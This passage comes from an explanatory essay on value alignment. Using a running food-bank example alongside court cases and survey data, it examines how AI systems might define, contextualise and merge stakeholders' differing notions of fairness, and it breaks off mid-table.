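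To score a community's behaviour, they multiply the importance of each property by how far the behaviour satisfies it, add up the results, and divide by the number of properties. In their example, incentives to volunteer work moderately well, so p1 is satisfied to degree 0.5, and rules about sharing tasks work very well, so p3 is satisfied to degree 0.9. For this calculation they set the importance of p1 at 1 and of p3 at 0.5, in place of the mothers' revised numbers:

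alignment = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475

The divisor is 2 because p2 is switched off. Keeping p2 in the count with an importance of zero would lower the score to 0.32, so a switched-off property has to be removed from the count as well as the sum.

The same behaviour scores 0.515 with the mothers' revised numbers and 0.81 with those of the volunteers for older people. Part of that gap comes from the formula, which divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance. The highest possible score is 0.75 for the mothers and 0.9 for the volunteers, so the behaviour reaches 69% of the maximum for the mothers and 90% for the volunteers. The raw scores would therefore mislead anyone who compared them to find out which community was fairer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the need for such comparisons as one reason to seek a single grounding that a whole society can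 share.

### Learning what matters in a setting

The quality of a taxonomy depends on what people put into it, and most people find it hard to list their values when asked. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, tested a method called Axies that starts from what people have already written about a topic. They used the reasons Dutch citizens gave for their choices in two public consultations in spring 2020. The consultation on relaxing Covid-19 restrictions had 59,461 written opinions, and the one on a municipality's energy policy had 3,221.

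Six researchers, in two groups of three, worked on both topics. A program chose each opinion to be as different as possible from those the group had already seen, so nobody had to read the whole collection. For each opinion, a researcher named the value behind it and added keywords. After a little over an hour, each group spent nearly two hours merging its members' lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values. The group also wrote a sentence for each value on what someone who held it would aim for. The four finished lists each had 9 to 14 values.

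Liscio and colleagues compared these lists with ten general values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and benevolence. Two graduate students with a background in policy rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They rated the Covid values highest for Covid decisions and the energy values highest for energy decisions. Then 72 online workers used the lists to label 100 opinions from each consultation. They applied the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's and agreed with one another more when using them, although agreement was low with every list. But they found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values.

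The two groups divided up fairness differently, even when they read about the same topic. For energy, one group listed a single value called "fairness", and the other listed "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits", which together mean much the same thing. Naming the context had narrowed the possible meanings but still left more than one. The lists also don't provide a grounding, because somebody would still have to turn "regional benefits" into something a program can check.

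Little of the later work has taken that last step. *EAVIT* (2025) uses language models to identify values in text, but works with Schwartz's general list. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) let a person's value weights change with the context, so a driver might weigh ecology differently on a business trip than on holiday. But they keep the grounding of ecology the same for everyone in every context, and leave varying it to future work.

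*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes a project at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona that comes closer. Doctors read cases that each give a patient's condition, an action, and the change that followed. They mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An algorithm is then meant to find the formulas that best fit the doctors' marks, which would give the hospital its own groundings. The study was still in progress when Osman described it.

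### Who decides where a context ends

Axies assumes that someone has already defined the context, which Liscio and colleagues acknowledge is a hard problem. They add that healthcare workers, as a separate group of stakeholders, would be a different context from the general public. But if every group counts as a context, indexing is the same as giving each group its own grounding. Groups and contexts are also hard to separate in data. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues grouped train travellers by the trips they chose, the groups partly reflected why people were travelling, such as for shopping or business.

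Osman and d'Inverno propose defining a context by a set of properties, so that a system is in the context when all of them hold. But contexts can be very fine-grained, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns that they can change from one decision to the next. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt point out that a system that took the time of day into account might weigh values differently at 9:00 and at 9:01. They recommend only a few contexts, with rules that people can understand.

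That is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle who writes the rules. Suppose everyone at the food bank agrees that need should be the test in a winter emergency. The charity says the emergency lasts from November to March, about 22 weeks, because heating bills leave poor households with less money for food. The volunteers say it covers only the weeks when the council opens its night shelter, and last year there were two. Although they agree about what fairness means in an emergency, they still disagree about how to allocate parcels for about 20 weeks of the year.

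Even so, they have narrowed the dispute from the whole year to 20 weeks, and dates and temperatures may be easier to agree on than the nature of fairness. They could also fix the boundary in summer, when it is harder to tailor it to a particular household. But this all depends on the charity accepting equal parcels in ordinary weeks, and its score of −1.0 for that policy suggests that it won't.

### When everyone is in the same context

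The scores in the food-bank table are for ordinary weekly parcels. The volunteers and the charity rank the policies in opposite orders in that setting, and they would still do so if they agreed about emergencies. Letting the meaning vary with the context therefore does not resolve a conflict between people who share both a context and a decision.

Researchers who let a value's meaning vary with context accept that people in the same context can still define it differently. Osman and d'Inverno imagine three mothers in the same uHelp community who each hold a different taxonomy of fairness. They suggest merging the three taxonomies with a formula, and leave for future work the question of how a group should reach agreement. Montes and colleagues likewise allow for designers who give different agents conflicting goals for the same value, and expect the agents to vote, argue or negotiate.

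One reply is that people who seem to share a context may find a relevant difference if they look harder. This can work. For example, people might settle the COMPAS dispute by using one test for scores that trigger a penalty and another for scores that serve only as estimates. But a judge who reads the score as an estimate and then detains the defendant because of it uses it in both ways.

The food bank could also invent a difference between contexts by giving equal parcels in odd-numbered weeks and putting the poorest first in even-numbered ones. That might be a reasonable bargain, but need is no more relevant to fairness in week 12 than in week 11, so the stakeholders would be taking turns and would still disagree about what fairness requires.

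### The problem of lost disagreement

Indexing can also remove disagreements it should preserve. Suppose "fair" means "fair by the volunteers' standard" when a volunteer says it, and "fair by the charity's standard" when a charity worker says it. The volunteer who calls equal parcels fair and the charity worker who calls them unfair are then both right, and it is hard to see what they disagree about. Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement.

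Contextualism is the view that a claim about what is right, or what someone ought to do, is incomplete until the context supplies a standard. Critics object that it has trouble explaining moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* shows the problem in its simplest form. Jane says that eating meat is wrong, and Eric says that it is permitted. If each is only reporting an attitude, Jane's belief that she disapproves and Eric's belief that he doesn't can both be true, yet the two seem to be a standard example of people who disagree about morality.

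A partial answer is that context can matter in two ways, which Björnsson (2019) distinguishes in *Contextualism in Ethics*. It can change what is right, as when an emergency makes it permissible to break a promise, or it can change what moral words mean. In the first kind of case, the meaning stays the same, so people can still disagree. For example, people who think that gender equality requires equal pay at work and shared chores at home can mean the same thing by "equality" in both settings, and anyone who thinks it requires neither disagrees with them. Many context-indexed groundings are like this, since one concept can have several groundings.

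The problem remains when the standards differ, as the volunteers' and the charity's do. In *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, Björnsson and Finlay (2010) argue that people deciding what to do mainly want to promote certain values, not to establish whether particular sentences are true. On this view, the volunteers and the charity can both speak truly and still oppose each other, because they want the food bank to promote different things. Björnsson and Finlay add that listeners who call a moral claim false are sometimes judging a different claim from the one the speaker made.

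Robin McKenna replies in *Disagreeing about 'Ought'* (2014) that this accounts for how people deliberate and give advice, but not for how they report disagreements. For example, the word "here" plainly depends on context. If someone in Leeds says "it's raining here" and someone in Lisbon says "it isn't raining here", nobody would report that they disagree about whether it is raining here. But people would naturally report that the volunteers and the charity disagree about whether equal parcels are fair.

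Ordinary judgements give the contextualist some support. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2016), Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe asked people about pairs of speakers who made conflicting moral claims. In some cases, people tended to say that the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be wrong. This fits Plunkett and Sundell's view that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by a word. On their view, people can also use a word to negotiate which standard to use in a context, so the volunteers and the charity could be disagreeing about whose standard should apply to this week's parcels.

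Software can also miss a disagreement. The volunteers and the charity have a discordance of 1, the maximum, when both groundings are stored under "fairness, weekly parcels". If a programmer files one under "fairness, volunteers" and the other under "fairness, charity", a program that compares groundings only within a context will find no conflict, although the two sides still want different households to get the food.

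### The margin of appreciation

For half a century, the European Court of Human Rights has let the meaning of some values vary between countries. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict free expression when this is necessary in a democratic society to protect morals. In 1971 an English court convicted the publisher Richard Handyside over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book for schoolchildren with a section on sex. The book had already appeared in many other European countries, and authorities in Northern Ireland took no action against it.

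In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Court held by 13 votes to 1 that the conviction did not violate the Convention. It found no uniform European conception of morals, and thought that national authorities were usually better placed to judge what morals required because they were closer to their own societies. It called the latitude this gave states a margin of appreciation, but kept the power to decide whether a state had exceeded it.

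The Court used this power in *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981). Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man from Belfast, challenged a law that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland. The government cited the region's more conservative moral climate. The Court accepted that this was relevant but ruled for Dudgeon by 15 votes to 4, because the law intruded on a very intimate part of private life and most member states no longer had such a law. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the Court left Ireland a broad margin even though most member states allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did. It is therefore hard to predict how much agreement among states will narrow the margin.

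Some critics object to the margin of appreciation itself. In a partly dissenting opinion in *Z v. Finland* (1997), Judge Jan De Meyer urged the Court to stop using the concept, arguing that states should have no latitude to decide what is acceptable on human rights. Eyal Benvenisti, in *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards* (1999), argues that the doctrine is hard to reconcile with the universality of human rights. He is especially critical of its use in conflicts between majorities and minorities, because a minority that has lost in national politics may have only the Court to turn to. Dudgeon's case shows that context-indexing in general raises the same problem. He lived in Northern Ireland, so a definition of morals that reflected "the local context" would have reflected his neighbours' views and not his own.

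In *Two Concepts of the Margin of Appreciation* (2006), George Letsas finds that the doctrine is ambiguous. Sometimes the Court means that a restriction is justified, and sometimes only that it should defer to the national authorities without settling whether it is. The same ambiguity arises whenever a value's meaning is tied to a context. "Equal parcels are fair at the weekly counter" is a claim about fairness, which the charity can dispute. But if the claim is about authority, and means only that the people who run the counter decide what is fair there, the charity could accept it and still think that they had decided badly.

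The member states have endorsed the doctrine. Protocol No. 15, an amendment that came into force in 2021, added the margin of appreciation to the Convention's preamble, along with the principle that states are primarily responsible for securing the Convention's rights. The arrangement also partly answers the worry about lost disagreement. Because the Court enforces an outer limit, an outsider or a local minority can still argue that a state has got its own values wrong.

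The food bank could adopt a similar arrangement, since all three stakeholders agree that serving the volunteers' friends first is unfair in any setting. Each setting could have its own rule within that limit. But the weekly counter would still need one rule for its parcels, and the three policies the stakeholders are arguing about all fall within the limit.

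## Merging the groundings into one by formula

The weekly counter needs one fairness score for each policy, which simple arithmetic can supply. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, average everyone's scores. They concede that a different method, such as one that aims at equality between people, could give a very different result. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, express a family of methods as one formula with an adjustable setting, p. The formula yields a consensus grounding, which the whole group adopts even though its members began with different ones.

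### How the formula works

Each stakeholder fills in a judgement matrix, with a row for each value and a column for each action. Each cell holds a score from −1 to 1 for how well the action serves the value. A second matrix scores not performing each action, because failing to help at an accident may count against a value more than helping counts for it. The food bank has only one value, so each stakeholder's matrix is a single row, shown as a column in the food-bank table.

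The formula finds the merged scores that lie closest to everybody's own. Let A_j(e) be stakeholder j's score for option e, and C(e) the merged score. The distance to minimise is

distance = [sum over all j and e of s_j × |A_j(e) − C(e)|^p]^(1/p)

The number s_j is the stakeholder's influence, which could be equal for everyone or proportional to the number of people each stakeholder represents. The exponent p can be any number from 1 upwards and determines how much more a large gap counts than a small one. A gap of 0.8 counts twice as much as a gap of 0.4 when p is 1, four times as much when p is 2, and about a thousand times as much when p is 10.

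Three settings have simple solutions for a single option when everyone has equal influence:

- At p = 1 the merged score is the median. Raising it slightly brings it closer to everyone who scored the option higher, and takes it equally far from everyone who scored it lower. This reduces the total distance as long as more people are above the merged score than below it, so the best place to stop is the middle score.
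- At p = 2 it is the mean. The sum of the squared gaps has a slope of 2 × the sum of (C − A_j), which is zero when C is the average of the scores.
- At p = ∞ only the largest gap counts. The merged score that makes this gap as small as possible is the midpoint between the highest score and the lowest.

A similar formula merges the value weights in a separate step. Lera-Leri and colleagues record each person's preference between two values as a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference, and then look for the merged preferences closest to the individual ones. The two steps can use different settings of p.

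### Three settings and three winners

Applied to each of the food bank's policies in turn, the three settings give these merged scores:

| Policy | Median (p = 1) | Mean (p = 2) | Midpoint (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parcels | 0.6 | 0.07 | −0.2 |
| Parcels by household size | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Priority for the poorest | −0.3 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Parcels by household size score 0.2 whatever the value of p, because the stakeholders' scores for them (−0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) are evenly spaced. On each of the other two policies, the volunteers and the council give identical scores and the charity's is far from theirs, so the merged score moves towards the charity's score as p rises. Equal parcels win when p is below about 1.63, parcels by household size win between about 1.63 and 2.47, and priority for the poorest wins above that.

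Changing the stakeholders' influence can have the same effect as changing p. If the charity counts twice and p stays at 2, the merged scores are −0.2, 0.2 and 0.35, the same as in the midpoint column. At p = ∞, influence makes no difference, so a stakeholder who speaks for ten people can move the result as far as one who speaks for ten thousand.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, connecting the latter with Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The labels fit if people want the official scores to be close to their own, but fit badly if people want a policy that is fair by their own standard. In the second case, a utilitarian would add up the scores and choose parcels by household size, which total 0.6, compared with 0.4 for priority for the poorest and 0.2 for equal parcels. A follower of Rawls would choose the same policy, because nobody scores it below −0.1.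 Yet this policy ranks first at neither p = 1 nor p = ∞.

The midpoint column also depends on a choice about how to break ties. At p = ∞ the formula minimises the largest gap in the table, which is for equal parcels. The scores for that policy are 1.6 apart, so any merged score is at least 0.8 from one of them, and only −0.2 keeps the gap to 0.8. The other two merged scores can take any value that doesn't create a larger gap. Parcels by household size can score anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, and priority for the poorest anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. Either policy could win, depending on how the software breaks ties. Using midpoints throughout is a sensible tie-break, since the merged scores approach them as p grows, but somebody has to write it into the program.

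### Trials on survey data

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes, with 34 countries as the stakeholders. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. Lera-Leri and colleagues added more settings of p in the 2024 version. The merged preference for religiosity over permissiveness was:

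| Setting | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| p = 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| p = 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| p = ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Numbers above 0.5 favour religiosity. Weighting countries by population favours permissiveness at low settings of p, because Germany, France and Britain are large and lean permissive, but the result switches to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞, the result is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), and the other 32 countries have no effect. The weighting also changes the groundings, so that at p = 1 adoption by same-sex couples counts against both values when countries are weighted equally and in favour of both when they are weighted by population.

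Seventeen countries lean towards religiosity and seventeen towards permissiveness, so every number between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 is an equally good median. The 0.504 is only one of these numbers, and whether Europe appears to favour religiosity at that setting depends on which one the software returns.

Ties also affect the groundings at p = ∞. The 2022 paper puts the merged score of divorce for permissiveness at 0.234, and the 2024 paper puts it at 0.159, although their results at p = 1 are identical. Of the merged scores in the two groundings, only the one for same-sex adoption and permissiveness, on which the countries differ most, is the same at p = ∞. As at the food bank, the formula fixes the most disputed cell but lets the others vary within limits.

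The data are crude stand-ins for what the method needs. The share of people in a country who say religion is important in their lives serves as its preference for religiosity, and everyone else counts towards permissiveness. Religious people's opinions of divorce serve as the country's judgement of how well divorce promotes religiosity. Religious Danes were fairly accepting of divorce, so in the model divorce promotes religiosity in Denmark, with a score of 0.53. Lera-Leri and colleagues say they only want to illustrate the method. The trial shows that p and the countries' influence can reverse a result, but it doesn't show what Europeans mean by either value.

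The 2024 paper also merges the groundings of 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, who had divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. A program used the points and explanations to estimate which of five values each resident thought relevant to each policy, recording 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. At p = 1 the merged grounding is all zeros, because no majority connected any value with any policy. The most common connection, made by 45% of residents, was between leadership and the municipality taking charge. At p = ∞ every cell is 0.5, halfway between the 1s recorded for some residents and the 0s recorded for others. Only the mean gives useful information, which is the share of residents who made each connection.

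### Who sets p

In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) give advice on choosing p for participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. They recommend p = 1 where people largely agree, or where the organisers want to limit the influence of a small group trying to wreck the process. They recommend p = ∞ where a minority has much more at stake than everyone else, such as people who can't use a building until a ramp replaces its stairs. Settings in between could compensate for uneven turnout. Only about 6.5% of Parisians took part in the city's 2023 budget, and wealthier people tend to be overrepresented in such votes.

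An organiser can follow this advice only after deciding whether the people with unusual views are wreckers or a neglected minority. At the food bank, the charity is the outlier, and the stakeholders are arguing about whether its concern for the poorest should outweigh the others' views. Lera-Leri and colleagues hope to let each group member choose their own p in future. But anyone who had seen the food bank's results would choose the p that produced the result they preferred, so the volunteers and the council would want p = 1 and the charity p = ∞.

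### Overstating one's scores

So far the stakeholders have all been honest. Suppose the food bank uses the mean, and the volunteers exaggerate their scores, reporting 1, −1 and −1 instead of 0.6, −0.1 and −0.3. Equal parcels now average 0.2 and the other two policies −0.1, so the volunteers get their favourite policy. The charity can't reverse this by exaggerating too, because its honest scores for equal parcels and priority for the poorest were already at the ends of the scale. It could raise its score for parcels by household size from 0.2 to 1, but that policy would still average only 0.17.

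The same exaggeration leaves every median unchanged. For example, the middle score for equal parcels is 0.6 whether the volunteers report 0.6 or 1. This is an advantage of p = 1, but the same feature makes the median insensitive to how strongly the charity objects. Midpoints depend entirely on the extreme scores, so the volunteers' exaggeration raises the midpoint for equal parcels to 0, where it ties with priority for the poorest.

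The food bank could stretch everyone's scores so that each stakeholder's favourite policy gets 1 and their least favourite gets −1. The volunteers would then gain nothing by exaggerating their highest and lowest scores. But with honest scores, stretching raises the mean for equal parcels to 0.33, compared with 0.14 for parcels by household size and −0.33 for priority for the poorest. The volunteers get the result they could otherwise have got only by giving dishonest scores, because stretching discards the information that they felt less strongly than the charity.

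How often people would exaggerate is an open question. The Europeans in the survey did not know that anyone would merge their answers, so their answers are a poor guide to how people would respond if the merged scores determined how much food they got.

### When the most important value stops counting

Honest scores can also cause problems. Abia and colleagues describe two people who both think security is the most important value. One thinks widespread gun ownership promotes it, because people can defend themselves, and the other wants strict gun control. Suppose they score carrying a gun at +1 and −1 for security. The mean and the midpoint are both 0, and at p = 1 every number from −1 to 1 is equally good. With a score of 0, the merged value system still ranks security first, but security counts neither for nor against carrying guns.

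A minor value can then settle the question. Say both people give security a weight of 0.9 and economy a weight of 0.1, and both score carrying a gun at −0.5 for economy because guns cost money. One person's overall score for carrying guns is 0.85 and the other's is −0.95. The merged score is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05

So the group comes out against carrying guns because of the price, which neither person thinks is very important.

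Abia and colleagues conclude that merging groundings suits people who differ slightly about a value, not people with opposite views of it. A merged score doesn't show how far apart people were, since two people with opposite views on guns can produce the same 0 as two people who are neutral. Anyone who publishes merged scores should therefore also publish the spread of the original scores.

### The order of merging

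The two people in the gun example gave security the same weight. Abia Alonso (2025), in a master's thesis, points to a further problem that arises when the weights differ as well. Lera-Leri and colleagues merge the weights without considering what each person meant by the value. Suppose the person who favours guns gives security a weight of 0.8, the person who opposes them gives it 0.2, and their other values are neutral on the subject. The group can average the weights and the scores separately and then multiply, or it can let each person multiply first and average the final scores:

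separately: (0.8 + 0.2)/2 × (1 − 1)/2 = 0.5 × 0 = 0

final scores: (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1))/2 = 0.6/2 = 0.3

The results differ because the person who cares more about security also thinks guns promote it, and averaging the weights and scores separately loses this connection. The difference of 0.3 is the covariance between the weights and the scores. It is zero if everyone has the same weights or the same groundings, so with averages the order can matter only when people disagree about both.

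Merging the final scores keeps the connection, but it doesn't produce a consensus grounding. The group would learn that on balance it mildly favours carrying guns, and would still have no shared definition of security. That may be enough for a single decision, but it is less useful to someone who has to write a definition into software and explain it to the public.

### Voting on a definition

A group can also put a definition to the vote one statement at a time. Suppose the food bank's three trustees agree that a policy is fair if it follows a public rule and reaches people in need, and not otherwise. They vote on parcels by household size:

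| | Follows a public rule | Reaches people in need | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Bilal | yes | no | no |
| Carol | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each trustee is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can happen when several judges apply one legal doctrine. The policy counts as fair if the trustees vote on the conditions, but not if they vote on the verdict.

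Porello and Endriss (2014), in *Ontology Merging as Social Choice*, examine the paradox in ontologies, which are lists of definitions and facts that a computer can reason with. Leaving a statement out of an ontology doesn't deny it, so a majority list that contained the two conditions but didn't mention fairness would be incomplete, not contradictory. But suppose the trustees can also record a policy as unfair, and agree that no policy is both fair and unfair. If Bilal and Carol record parcels by household size as unfair, the majority list will contain "unfair" alongside two conditions that together imply "fair", and a computer could derive a contradiction from it.

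Stakeholders may disagree about the definitions themselves. Porello, Troquard and colleagues, in *Two Approaches to Ontology Aggregation Based on Axiom Weakening*, imagine three voters with different ideas of left-wing policy. Two of the three accept that Switzerland raises wages, two accept that it raises welfare, and two accept that a country that raises welfare does not raise wages. These statements can't all be true, and no voter accepts all three, but a majority vote on each one would adopt them all.

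A different voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for decisions like the trustees', no rule can simultaneously treat all voters alike, treat all statements alike, decide each statement only by the votes on that statement, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

Porello and Endriss describe several procedures that do so. The group can accept statements in order of support, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. It can choose the consistent list that leaves out the fewest of the voters' statements. It can also settle the definitions before the facts, or the facts before the definitions. In the trustees' case, "follows a public rule", "reaches people in need" and "unfair" have two votes each, so under the first procedure a tie-break determines which one the group drops. The second procedure drops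 "unfair" because that leaves out only two statements, Bilal's and Carol's verdicts. Dropping either condition instead would leave out three: the two votes for that condition and Ann's "fair".

Porello and colleagues propose weakening a statement that causes a contradiction instead of deleting it. In their example, "Switzerland raises wages" might become "Switzerland has a left-wing policy", which removes the contradiction. They tested two procedures for this on seven biomedical ontologies, with simulated voters who had random priorities. In one, the voters took a majority vote, and a program then weakened statements until the list was consistent. In the other, the voters took turns adding statements and weakened any that would have caused a contradiction.

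Taking turns preserved slightly more of each voter's beliefs, with average scores of 0.90 to 0.94, against 0.88 to 0.91 for voting. Voting did better on a stricter measure that also penalised statements the voter had not accepted, with 0.76 to 0.80 against 0.64 to 0.73. The better procedure depends on whether people mind more about losing their own statements or about having other people's included.

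### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) that a unanimous preference has less authority when people hold it for conflicting reasons. In a well-known example from Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, two men agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor argument for letting the duel go ahead.

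Something similar can happen with values. Suppose somebody proposes that anyone who is at the food bank at closing time may take whatever food remains. A volunteer thinks this is fair, because everyone there has the same chance, but not thrifty, because people will take more than they eat. A charity worker thinks it is unfair, because the neediest people can't wait until closing time, but thrifty, because the food bank will throw nothing away. They disagree about what both words mean, and also about which value matters more:

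| | Fairness: weight | Fairness: score | Thrift: weight | Thrift: score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Charity worker | 0.2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Separate averages | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both people support the proposal, but the merged value system opposes it. Averaging their final scores would give 0.2 and respect their agreement.

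Mongin's argument partly defends the separate averages. The volunteer supports the proposal because of a view of fairness that the charity worker rejects, and the charity worker supports it because of a view of thrift that the volunteer rejects. If each accepted the other's criticism, both would oppose the proposal, but if each accepted the other's reason in favour, both would support it more strongly. In the duel, events will prove at least one man wrong, but no event will do that here. It would be hard to tell two people that they may not do what they both want because of an average that neither accepts. The food bank could reasonably adopt the proposal, but it shouldn't treat the vote as evidence that they now agree about what is fair.

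Porello and Endriss show that protecting such agreements in general is demanding. They consider the requirement that any conclusion that follows from every person's list must also follow from the merged list. Majority voting doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose three people agree that "in need", "short of food" and "eligible" all describe the same households, but each records the Smiths under a different one of these terms. Each person's list implies that the Smiths are eligible, but each term gets only one vote, so the Smiths don't appear on the merged list.

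Porello and Endriss prove that only two rules meet this requirement while treating voters alike, treating statements alike and deciding each statement separately. One rule accepts every statement that anybody has made, and the other accepts every possible statement. Neither would help the food bank, because the merged list would still include the rival definitions of fairness.

### Repairs

Some of the proposed repairs limit what the group merges. Abia and colleagues suggest leaving out any value for which people's scores vary by more than a set limit. People who agreed about thrift but not about security would then have a merged grounding for thrift alone. The food bank can't use this repair, because fairness is the only value in its software's instructions. A group could also settle for several agreements instead of one, as *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) proposes.

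Another solution is to split the disputed value. Abia and colleagues would replace "security" with "public security" and "private security". Gun owners and supporters of gun control could then agree on how carrying a gun affects each, and disagree only about which matters more. Abia Alonso makes this agreement part of the method by requiring everyone to share the same groundings.

The food bank could split fairness into the volunteers' fair-1, the council's fair-2 and the charity's fair-3. Each stakeholder's present scores would become the shared grounding for their version. If each stakeholder gives all the weight to their own version, the average weights are a third each, and the final scores are 0.07, 0.2 and 0.13, the same as under the mean. With medians, every version gets a weight of 0, because two of the three stakeholders give it no weight. Splitting the value helps only if people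 give some weight to one another's versions. For example, a volunteer who sees some point in helping the poorest first could give fair-3 a weight of 0.2, which the single label did not allow.

A more ambitious proposal is to judge merged values by the decisions they lead to. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso 2025) calls this minimal decision divergence. One works out what each person's own value system would decide, then looks for the merged value system whose decisions differ least from those. In a participatory budget, each resident's values would favor a set of projects, and the merged values should lead to a set as similar as possible to all of them. This would avoid the trouble with the closing-time proposal, since a merged value system that rejected that proposal would diverge from both people's decisions.

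Abia Alonso and colleagues leave constructing such a method to future work, and warn that it may need too much computing power when there are many possible decisions. The thesis develops a version for people who share their groundings and differ only in their weights. This version uses the weights that bring the merged scores for actions as close as possible to each person's own. At p = 2 the result is the ordinary mean, because averaging the weights also averages the final scores, so the method can make a difference only at other values of p.

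The measure of divergence matters as much as p did. If the food bank compares only which policy comes first, equal parcels differ from one stakeholder's first choice, priority for the poorest from two, and parcels by household size from all three. Equal parcels therefore win, as they would in a simple majority vote. They also win if the food bank compares whole rankings and minimises the average discordance. If it minimises the largest discordance instead, four of the six possible rankings tie, and each policy comes first in at least one of them.

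A system can let a model of each stakeholder vote on every decision, as in the WeBuildAI project for a food charity. This avoids merging their values, but the result still depends on the voting rule and on which stakeholders are modeled.

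## Giving each group its own grounding

The mean of the food bank's scores makes parcels by household size the fairest policy, but no stakeholder ranks that policy first. If the food bank used the mean, it would be acting on a definition of fairness that nobody holds. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn that when people cluster around different views, a single consensus may represent none of them, and they recommend looking for several consensuses instead. At the food bank, for example, the volunteers and the council could share one grounding while the charity kept its own.

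### How separate agreements form

In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues propose a way to find the groups and their agreements at the same time. Their example has four friends who can travel by private car or share one, and who care about power, tradition and safety. Each friend scores both options on each value from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and gives each value a weight. Each cell below lists power, tradition and safety in that order.

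| | Private car | Car sharing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Friend 2 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| Friend 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Friend 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

Friend 2 is used to sharing cars, so sharing is the traditional choice for him, and he thinks he drives badly, so it is also the safer one. The six scores form a person's decision matrix, which is their grounding of the three values. The method then has five steps:

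1. Each person sets a limit on how far the agreed matrix may be from their own, and another for the weights.
2. Two people link up if their matrices are closer together than the smaller of their two limits, and their weights are too. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
3. Everyone moves their scores a little towards those of the people they are linked to, and a little back towards their own original scores.
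4. People drop links to anyone who is now too far away and add links to anyone who has come close enough.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4. The pull back towards the original scores weakens over time, so people who stay linked, directly or through others, end up with the same matrix and weights.

People resist changes most on the values they care about. For each score, a person's loss is

loss = ((agreed score − own score) ÷ (1 − weight of the value))²

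A one-point change in a safety score gives Friend 2, whose weight for safety is 0.6, a loss of 6.25, and Friend 1, whose weight is 0.2, a loss of about 1.56. Each group chooses the scores that minimise its total loss. If all four friends formed one group, they would rate the private car's safety at about 3.1. This is below the plain average of 3.5 because Friend 2's score of 3 counts four times as much as Friend 1's score of 7.

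The limits determine which friends reach an agreement. Suppose the friends all set loose limits for weights and share one limit for matrices. The matrices of Friends 3 and 4 are 4.7 apart, those of Friends 2 and 3 are 6.6 apart, and Friend 1's is at least 8.1 from any other. With a limit of 5, Friends 3 and 4 reach an agreement and the other two keep their own matrices. With a limit of 7, Friend 2 joins them, and with a limit of 15 all four agree.

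At a limit of 7, Friends 2 and 4 end up in the same group although they start 8.1 apart, because both are close enough to Friend 3. Longer chains can move people past their own limits. If five people are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale, each with a limit of 1.1, each links to the next and they all agree on 2, which is almost twice as far as the people at the ends were willing to go. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define an acceptable agreement as one within every member's limits, but their procedure checks only the distance between people's current positions. Comparing the final agreement with everyone's original scores would fix this.

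### Dutch residents and European countries

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on data from the two sources that Lera-Leri and colleagues had used, the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân and the European Values Study. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would move, so the researchers worked out a limit from the distances between every pair of participants. They gave everyone the same limit, taken from a quartile of those distances or from the largest one.

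| Limit | Groups among 876 residents | Groups among 36 countries |
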